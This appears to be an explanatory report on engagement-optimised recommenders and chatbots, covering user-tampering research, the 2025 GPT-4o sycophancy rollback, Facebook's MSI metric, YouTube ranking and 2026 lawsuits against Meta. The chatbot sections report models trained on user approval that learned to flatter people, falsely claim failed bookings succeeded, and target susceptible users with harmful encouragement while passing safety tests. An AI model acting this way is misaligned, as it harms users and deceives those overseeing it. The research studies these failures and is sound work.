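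Mosleh and colleagues found that, on all seven social media platforms they studied, a user's links to lower-quality sites got more likes and shares than the same user's links to higher-quality ones. The difference between the lowest-quality and highest-quality sites was about 7%. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. They conclude that part of the cause may be users' preferences, perhaps for novel, negative or moralising content.

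This makes the problem harder to fix, because a platform's engagement data would favour lower-quality news before any algorithm used them. A system trained on those data would learn the preference and could strengthen it. On X, however, the link between low quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the link between low quality and engagement. Either the algorithm was limiting the reach of such posts, or the people who engaged with them had few followers.

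High-quality news was far more common and received more engagement in total, so the 7% should not be read as a general preference for bad news sources. The gap also came more from weak engagement with a few well-known outlets, such as The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, than from unusually high engagement with the worst sites. The study is observational, and a user's posts may differ in ways other than link quality.

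Mosleh and colleagues also found that engagement favoured conservative news on platforms where most news was conservative and liberal news where most was liberal, so neither side had a consistent advantage.

### How far to trust stated answers

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because people can state a preference without consequence and may not act on it. Someone may tell a researcher that they want careful reporting because that is the respectable answer. Kim and colleagues used fictional readers partly to reduce the pressure to give such answers, but that moved the answers further from what participants would want for themselves. Participants in the Twitter audit had to judge about 20 tweets in a row, and some may have tired and answered carelessly.

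The question "Do you want to see tweets like this?" is also ambiguous, because "like this" could refer to the topic, the author or the tone. A person may not want more posts about a war yet still think it important to have seen one. Ratings of individual posts can't capture preferences about the whole feed, such as wanting some politics but not ten political posts in a row.

Platforms can use both engagement data and survey answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many companies already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that doing so can improve retention. Combining the two signals helps most when their errors have different causes. Suppose that a survey score, like the engagement score in the earlier example, equals value plus an error with a standard deviation of 2. If the two errors are unrelated, an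 item that scores 5 on both has an expected value of 1.67, compared with 1 if only its engagement score is known.

The improvement shrinks if the errors overlap. A post that flatters someone's political side may get both a like and a good rating, whatever its value to them. If the two errors were identical, the survey would add nothing, and the expected value would still be 1.

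## Systems that learn to change or exploit their users

The models in the last section take the user's preferences as given and describe how well a platform infers them. But preferences also respond to what people see. Someone who watches chess videos for a week may come to want more chess. A system that plans ahead can therefore earn more reward by turning the user into someone who clicks more, which a system maximising immediate reward would gain nothing from doing.

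### When changing the user pays

Suppose neutral items get 5 clicks a day from a user. Polarising items get only 3 a day at first, but after three days the user's tastes have shifted, and polarising items then get 8 a day for good. Over a horizon of H days, where H is at least 3, the two strategies earn

neutral items: 5H

polarising items: 3 × 3 + 8(H − 3) = 8H − 15

A system that counts only today's clicks never starts polarising the user, because doing so earns 3 clicks today instead of 5. Over 5 days, both strategies earn 25 clicks. Polarising earns more over any longer horizon, and over 30 days it earns 225 clicks against 150. If the horizon is endless but the system discounts each day, polarising has the higher discounted total whenever the daily discount factor is above about 0.74.

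The system can learn to polarise users without a concept of polarisation. Its value function only has to assign a higher value to the user's state after three days of polarising content than before, and the reward includes no penalty for that change.

Finding the strategy is harder, because the system has to try three days of poor results, or find users in the logs who happened to have them, and then separate the later gain from noise. Crediting a podcast with two months of listening is hard for the same reason, so methods that solve this attribution problem for good purposes also make the strategy easier to learn. The horizon also has to be long enough to include the later gain. YouTube's window of 4 to 10 hours would be too short for a gain that follows three days of poor results, while the 14 days in Meta's system could include one.

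If polarising items got 6 clicks from the first day, even a system that doesn't plan ahead would show them and polarise the user as a side effect. A system that plans ahead can also learn to accept fewer clicks now in order to change the user and get more clicks later.

### User tampering in a simulated news feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, named this strategy and defined it formally. They model recommendation with a causal diagram. One path runs from the recommendation to the user's click and then to the reward, as the designers intend. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's hidden interests, and from those to later clicks and reward. A system can learn user tampering if it can raise its reward through the second path. To distinguish tampering from a mere side effect, they compare the system with one trained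 the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. The system exploits tampering if the two would make different recommendations in some situation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever the recommender shows partisan users something from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender trained on five such users in turn, from strong left to strong right. It used a simple form of Q-learning, chosen because it provably converges on the best policy.

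The learned policy had three phases for left-wing users. It spent most of the first quarter testing their responses to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users, now more partisan, clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise. The same phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in its training.

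Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into the simulation, drawing on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions. The result shows that a standard algorithm will learn to exploit such an effect where one exists, but it does not measure how often recommendations polarise real people.

A simple alternative policy, which recommended the first ten items at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. The researchers find it worrying that training kept converging on the manipulative policy despite this safer alternative. Ruling out tampering would also have reduced the reward only slightly in this setting. However, the alternative policy got some of the benefit of polarisation by chance, since about three of its ten random items came from the opposing side.

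One possible fix is to reward the system for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of the user's original preferences, so that changing those preferences doesn't increase its reward. But someone who developed an interest in politics independently would keep getting too little political content.

### Long horizons that nobody chose

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that other parts of the training can restore a system's incentive to change its users even when the discount factor is set to 0, which would seem to remove it. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, including changes in the people it serves.

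In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. An agent with a discount factor of 0 counts only the current reward, so it should never cooperate. Such agents passed the test under ordinary training. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents then cooperated, because this selection favours learners that are benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

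Even without selection, one kind of Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. It rarely changed its action, so it usually cooperated after cooperating, which made cooperation look more profitable than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender trained only to predict clicks. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. A recommender can become more accurate by learning about its users, by making them more predictable or by driving away the ones it predicts badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these.

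The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from the later effects of its own actions. It largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

A company that tries many ranking formulas and keeps those that retain users best is running a similar selection process. Krueger and colleagues did not test that case, but their results suggest that a system may have a long-term incentive even without reinforcement learning.

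### Estimating the shift and penalising it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. A model learns from past logs how preferences change in response to what people see. Designers then run the new recommender on simulated users and compare the resulting preferences with the users' initial preferences and with the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

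The same comparison can go into the reward. For each item a user picks, the penalised reward is

engagement under current preferences + engagement under initial preferences + engagement under natural preferences

A system that changes someone's tastes and then satisfies the new ones scores well on the first term and badly on the others.

The researchers tested this in a simulation where users drift towards preferences that the recommender satisfies more easily. Some preferences also make users more predictable, and therefore more profitable. Reinforcement learning drove most users into one such region. A short-sighted system, which maximised only immediate reward, pushed them the same way but less strongly. The average scores were:

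| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised reinforcement learning system had the highest engagement of the four, but the items it showed users had slightly negative value when judged by their earlier preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised system had less engagement than even the ordinary short-sighted one, so a company judged on engagement would have little reason to adopt it.

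These scores depend on exact knowledge of how preferences change. When the team trained the systems on a model learned from logs, the penalty still worked: the true sum was 15.52 with it and 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that system look much less harmful than it was.

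### Which changes count as illegitimate

The penalty applies to any departure from its baselines, even though people often want to change. A good teacher, for example, changes what students enjoy reading. Pinterest deliberately rewards its ranking system when people engage with images unlike any of their established interests, and few users would call that manipulation.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show why mathematics alone does not settle whether a system should change its user's preferences. In the example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure gives +100. Over more than two steps, the system maximises its reward by converting him. Bob would originally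 want the system never to show him such material, but once converted he would want it always to do so. The same rewards could describe a music service that gets someone past an initial dislike of jazz.

To choose a policy, designers have to decide whose judgement counts. The paper compares eight possible rules and finds faults in all of them. Five are:

| Whose judgement counts | Main difficulty |
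|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Converting Bob pays |
| The user's at the end | Converting Bob pays even sooner, because his first objection no longer counts |
| The user's at the start | If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one even if he later changes his mind |
| The user's, as it would have developed without the system | The system cannot help people improve on that path |
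| Every possible version of the user must prefer the policy to no system at all, or be indifferent | The system may have to do nothing |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to the first rule, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

Shortening the horizon isn't a general solution either. In the paper's clickbait example, misleading headlines raise clicks today but reduce trust later. A system with a short horizon keeps using them, while one with a longer horizon learns to stop. A longer horizon removes some harmful influence but rewards other kinds.

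The researchers are somewhat reassured that people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. This is partly fair, but a recommender can repeat a mistake with hundreds of millions of people, while a friend's bad advice affects only one.

Users may also resist. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. In a related model, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) finds that someone who gradually cuts down their use returns to their original opinion, but only by eventually giving up the platform. Both models assume that people notice when their preferences or opinions drift, which is least likely when the drift is slow.

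### What live recommenders have shown

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested on a live platform whether a recommender trained by reinforcement learning learns to change users' preferences to increase later reward. Older live tests also leave the question open. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that YouTube's REINFORCE experiments did not measure how preferences formed.

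*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the closest evidence from a live system. It studied a campaign of "sleep reminders" meant to reduce late-night use of a short-video platform. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had not discovered the strong demand for the promoted content from ordinary behaviour, and that it changed what it showed once the campaign revealed that demand.

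This is a lasting feedback loop between a recommender and its users, but according to that account, the demand already existed and the system changed. In user tampering, the system would change the users' demand.

A platform could test for user tampering with the design Google used to study ads blindness. It would give two groups of users recommenders with different horizons for some months, then give both groups the same recommender. Comparing the groups in the second period would show whether the longer horizon had changed people, though the platform would need further work to tell whether the change was a learned strategy or a side effect.

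### Chat models and simulated approval

The evidence is more direct for chatbots, because researchers and companies have described training them by reinforcement learning on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated users, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chat model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, other language models rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs up or down, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

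The team built four settings in which approval and the user's interests could come apart:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** A booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
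- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users disapprove of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encourage their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly. This behaviour maximises the model's reward because it gives each group what it approves of. The model still learned to do this when the cues to a user's gullibility were not explicit.

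Harm this selective is hard to detect. A random sample of 50 conversations would include one susceptible user on average. The model scored no worse than before training on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

Safeguards helped only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Another approach used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

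Williams and colleagues built the susceptible users into the simulation, so the experiment does not show how many real people would reward such replies. The therapy and politics conversations lasted only one exchange, so the model exploited users as they were and had no later reward to plan for. Only the advice setting clearly resembles user tampering, because there the model gained by changing what the user did next. Training over up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the models noticeably more harmful.

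### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data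 probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company did not publish a comparison with and without the new signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

The checks before release gave conflicting results. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in a live test seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the evaluation and live test results.

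The live test could not answer the question because it measured approval, one of the signals the update had trained the model on. The test was more a check that training had worked than a check for side effects.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when live tests look good.

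An earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A later New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, raises doubts about that remedy. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* cites the Times's finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model and was overruled when live tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds, from the same investigation, that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success.

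An OpenAI spokesperson said the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to" (Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). But people also come back for flattery, so measuring long-term satisfaction by return visits could still reward a system for flattering its users.

The trouble began before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times investigation, reports that executives were already getting emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The thumbs signal added in April cannot explain those conversations. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that GPT-4o learned to change its users over time. The simpler explanation is that it learned to give them a kind of answer they already tended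 to approve of.

### Evidence since the withdrawal

Meta has published a live experiment that isolates the effect of rewarding approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in the reward, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety:

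| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about 1 message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The reward model learned from these hearts, which people often leave when a conversation ends warmly. When this reward had the largest weight, the chatbot began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in several replies in a row. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to stay with the service, but a chatbot that keeps ending conversations seems unlikely to retain them.

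The model's predictions of the change in hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which was trained to earn hearts. This accuracy did not prevent the false goodbyes, because the problem was what hearts measured. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be most open to influence. The experiment did not examine whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently.

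Studies of flattery help explain why approval is a risky reward. In experiments described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model 6–9% more than one that was not. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings improved as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, but generally fell once the replies became openly sycophantic. Training on approval might therefore produce milder flattery than the crude kind that gave away the April update, and users like this milder kind more while testers are less likely to notice it.

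## Harms documented at Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have ranked what people see for at least a decade. Leaks, outside audits and lawsuits have produced far more evidence about them than exists about chatbots. Nearly all the evidence about these platforms concerns engagement ranking.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 people on Facebook were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, traces the company's response through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. Facebook introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and rebuilt its main feed around it in January 2018. The company presented MSI as a better proxy. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the feed, said Facebook had been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing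 interactions between people.

The metric gave points to each interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Each emoji reaction had been worth five likes since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, because posts that drew many of them tended to keep people engaged.

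Suppose a holiday photo gets 60 likes from close friends. It earns 60 points, because likes from close friends are not discounted. A political post that gets ten long, hostile comments from strangers earns 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points. The formula had no term for tone, so a quarrel scored as highly as a friendly conversation of the same length.

Facebook settled these weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Its analysts also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write in response. This second method measures how well a comment keeps people posting, which matters to a company whose users are posting less, but it doesn't measure whether the comment was worth having. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data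 & Society told Metz that the surveys seemed limited, since the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

Facebook's feed ranked posts by engagement, as X's does, and nothing in the documents Metz describes suggests that Facebook trained it by reinforcement learning. Facebook also used its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric as a goal for the team that ran the feed, so a change that provoked more arguments could count as a success.

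### What Facebook's researchers found

The change worked by the company's usual measures. Throughout 2018 it increased likes and comments between users, the number of daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed. But in April 2018 staff found that it was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September they had identified 11 countries where they mixed MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

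The evidence of harm came from several internal studies. In November 2018 a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and the same was true of 13 other publishers. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this in ways that harmed their audience. The analysis was correlational, and a shocking story can attract both clicks and angry comments by itself, but the ranking would have promoted such stories whether or not the comments caused the clicks.

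Another internal note, from April 2019, reported complaints from political parties in Europe. The parties said that engagement with their positive posts and posts about policy had collapsed, and that they had turned to attacks to make up for it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have an obvious reason to blame a platform for the tone of their campaigns. There is also no comparison showing what they would have posted under the old ranking. Still, parties in several countries made similar complaints. A test on individual users would miss the harm they describe, because the ranking changed what people posted as well as what they saw.

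Ranking may also change friendships. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a 2018 presentation by an employee who accepted that people use Facebook less when it turns ranking off. But the employee argued that good ranking hides posts from people one has little in common with, so adding another "friend" has no downside. As a result, the employee argued, friendship means less and people share fewer personal things. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the argument remained a hypothesis.

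### Cutting the weights

Facebook changed the formula several times. One signal in the formula predicted how much further interaction a post would generate if the user reshared it, and in 2020 the company stopped using this signal for posts about civic issues and health. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported on the MSI documents, found that staff had wanted to extend the change, but according to an internal message from April 2020, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to do so if it meant a material loss of MSI.

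Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction in stages, first to 1.5 points and then to zero in a change planned for around 1 October 2020. A proposal from that July shows that staff had also considered 0.5 and had asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public.

The Washington Post reported that, after Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, while their activity on Facebook did not fall. If that is right, the old weight had caused harm without increasing engagement. This is the clearest evidence in the Facebook documents that a particular weight caused harm, because only the weights and a few filters changed. It also shows that some of these problems are easy to fix once somebody decides to. The delay is harder to excuse because Facebook's researchers had found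 in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

Facebook disputes parts of this history. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. She said that significant research went into the metric, that the company ran three tests on some users before launch, and that it keeps refining the formula in response to research and feedback. Even if all of this is true, limited-time tests on some users could not have shown how publishers and parties would adapt once the whole service had changed.

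### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

In 2012 YouTube changed the proxy its recommendations optimised from clicks to watch time. Favouring videos that people were likely to click on had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, later wrote that views fell by 20% immediately after the change. YouTube kept the new metric and set itself a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

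The clearest account of how YouTube trained such a system came four years after the change, from Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. The ranking model learned from records of which recommended videos people had clicked on, but each click counted in proportion to the time the person then spent watching. The model therefore learned to predict

minutes watched ÷ showings without a click

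which is close to the average minutes per showing when clicks are rare. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. One with a misleading title gets 60 clicks, but people leave after half a minute on average. A cookery lesson gets 20 clicks and holds people for 5 minutes. The misleading video wins on clicks. On the new measure it scores 30/940, or about 0.03, and the lesson scores 100/980, or about 0.10.

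YouTube's watch-time ranking used ordinary prediction from past behaviour, with no value function for later visits. The REINFORCE candidate generator and the SlateQ test came later. Ranking by watch time solved the problem of misleading thumbnails, but it favours long videos, so an hour-long conspiracy film that people finish scores far better than a five-minute correction. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, argued publicly that the company's pursuit of watch time led it to promote such films.

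### Audits of extreme recommendations

People then began to worry that YouTube leads viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Early evidence gave this some support. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 330,000 videos and found that many people who commented on far-right channels had earlier commented only on milder ones. But the audit did not use personalised recommendations, and comments cannot show whether the algorithm caused the shift. YouTube's suggestions rarely led to the most extreme channels, except through a feature that recommended channels instead of videos.

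Later studies followed real viewers. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) examined the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no systematic evidence that YouTube's recommendations drove people to far-right videos. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked 1,181 people in 2020 and found that a few people who already scored high on measures of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels. These viewers mostly subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere, and YouTube seldom recommended such channels to people who didn't subscribe to similar ones.

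Automated accounts can isolate the algorithm's effect better because researchers control what the accounts watch. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 such accounts. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's political leaning, but the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the account kept watching. The share of recommendations from channels the researchers classed as problematic grew but never exceeded 2.5%. Even so, more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave automated accounts the histories of real users, then had some of them follow the recommendations. On average, these accounts watched less partisan content than the real users, and the difference was largest for heavy viewers of partisan videos.

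Taken together, the audits make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations were radicalising large numbers of ordinary viewers in the years they cover, although even a small share of YouTube's audience can still be many people. They provide much less evidence about 2012 to 2015, when optimisation for watch time was new and outsiders were not yet collecting data. In January 2019, YouTube changed the system to recommend less "borderline" material. It later reported that Americans were watching 70% less of this material through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. Studies after that change therefore tested a system that YouTube had already corrected. None of them could isolate the effect of any component trained by reinforcement learning.

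### Two verdicts in March 2026

The lawsuits of 2026 concerned compulsive use and child safety more than political content. On 24 March a jury in New Mexico found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. A day later, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child and awarded $6 million. The plaintiff, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms when she was young.

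The New Mexico and Los Angeles juries answered different questions. The judge in New Mexico told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used Meta's platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if somebody had. That verdict was about what Meta told its users, while the Los Angeles case was about how design affected one person. Neither jury had to find that ranked feeds harm teenagers in general.

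The companies asked the judge in Los Angeles to overturn the verdict. The judge refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)), as did YouTube.

By October another trial was under way against Meta and Snap, which makes Snapchat. CBS News covered the jury selection in *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

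### What the trials showed about time spent

In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about emails from 2014 and 2015 that set goals for increasing the time people spent on the company's apps. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to have such goals but had moved away from them. He also testified that people use a service more when it is valuable to them, an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues question with their example of a bowl of potato chips.

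The fullest public record of the internal evidence is the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which Judge Bryan Biedscheid issued on 6 August after a second, non-jury phase of the trial. It contains no numerical target for time spent, but it describes a staff presentation from May 2020 that included a graphic with arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. The presentation also described approval as a huge reward for teenagers and said that parts of the brain involved in judgement and foresight were still immature at that age. A 2023 presentation noted that engagement played an especially large part in the ranking of teenagers' feeds.

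In August 2022, Meta's researchers reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed behaviour associated with problematic use in a given week, and that 7.4% used it late at night, when it probably cut into their sleep. The figures do not represent diagnoses or show what caused the behaviour.

Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms who testified for the state, said that Meta's recommenders predict from moment to moment what a user is most likely to engage with. He said that the company commonly judged changes by very short experiments, and that it could measure value over longer periods and ask users more often what they value. The findings do not establish whether Meta used reinforcement learning in any of the feeds at issue.

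One of the worst harms in the record came from Instagram's account recommendations. In June 2019 Meta's staff found that Instagram users who followed children's accounts got recommendations for similar accounts. Of the accounts that Instagram recommended to people it had identified as groomers, 26% belonged to teenagers. The court's findings give no comparable figure for other adults. A system that recommends whatever users have shown interest in will recommend children's accounts to predators unless somebody adds a rule against it.

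### The New Mexico order and the settlement

When the second phase opened in May, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the state wanted fundamental changes to Meta's algorithms and that Meta had warned it might withdraw from New Mexico if the demands were impractical. Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the whole community. He compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. It must also change how its apps work for users under 18 in the state for five years.

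Three weeks later, on 26 August, Meta settled a larger case. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the agreement covers claims by 47 states and ended a federal trial in California that had begun the week before. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) puts the payment at up to $17.1 billion and says the agreement also covers the District of Columbia and several territories. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so the maximum payment equals about one month's revenue.

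| | New Mexico order | Settlement, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together | A "hard cap" on daily time, and pauses |
| Push notifications | None from 10 pm to 7 am, or during school hours in term | None during school hours on weekdays |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Limited |
| Recommending people | No minor's account recommended to an adult | No term reported |
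| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Unchanged | No term reported |
| Ranking of the feed | Unchanged | Controls on harmful content |

The New Mexico limits on notifications exempt urgent alerts and messages from people the user is connected to. The cap on time averages three hours a day, so it would affect only heavy users. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on the site, which would use up a month's allowance in under 19 days.

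Biedscheid refused to order any design changes to the ranking algorithms. He found the state's requests vague and thought they would probably conflict with free-speech law and with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He left autoplay and infinite scroll alone partly because Meta's competitors, who were not in court, would have kept them. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, welcomed the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limited his office, according to KANW (2026).

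Meta said it would appeal, and it has no deadline for introducing the changes (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta says it works to keep people safe and that the claims against it misrepresent the facts. When it announced the settlement, it presented the measures as a new standard for the industry and urged its rivals to adopt them.

### How strong is the evidence on mental health?

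Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a mental health crisis among New Mexico's young people. Much of the evidence was correlational. In a 2023 survey, high school students in the state who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used published studies and the survey data, adjusted for other factors, to estimate that 21% of those aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media.

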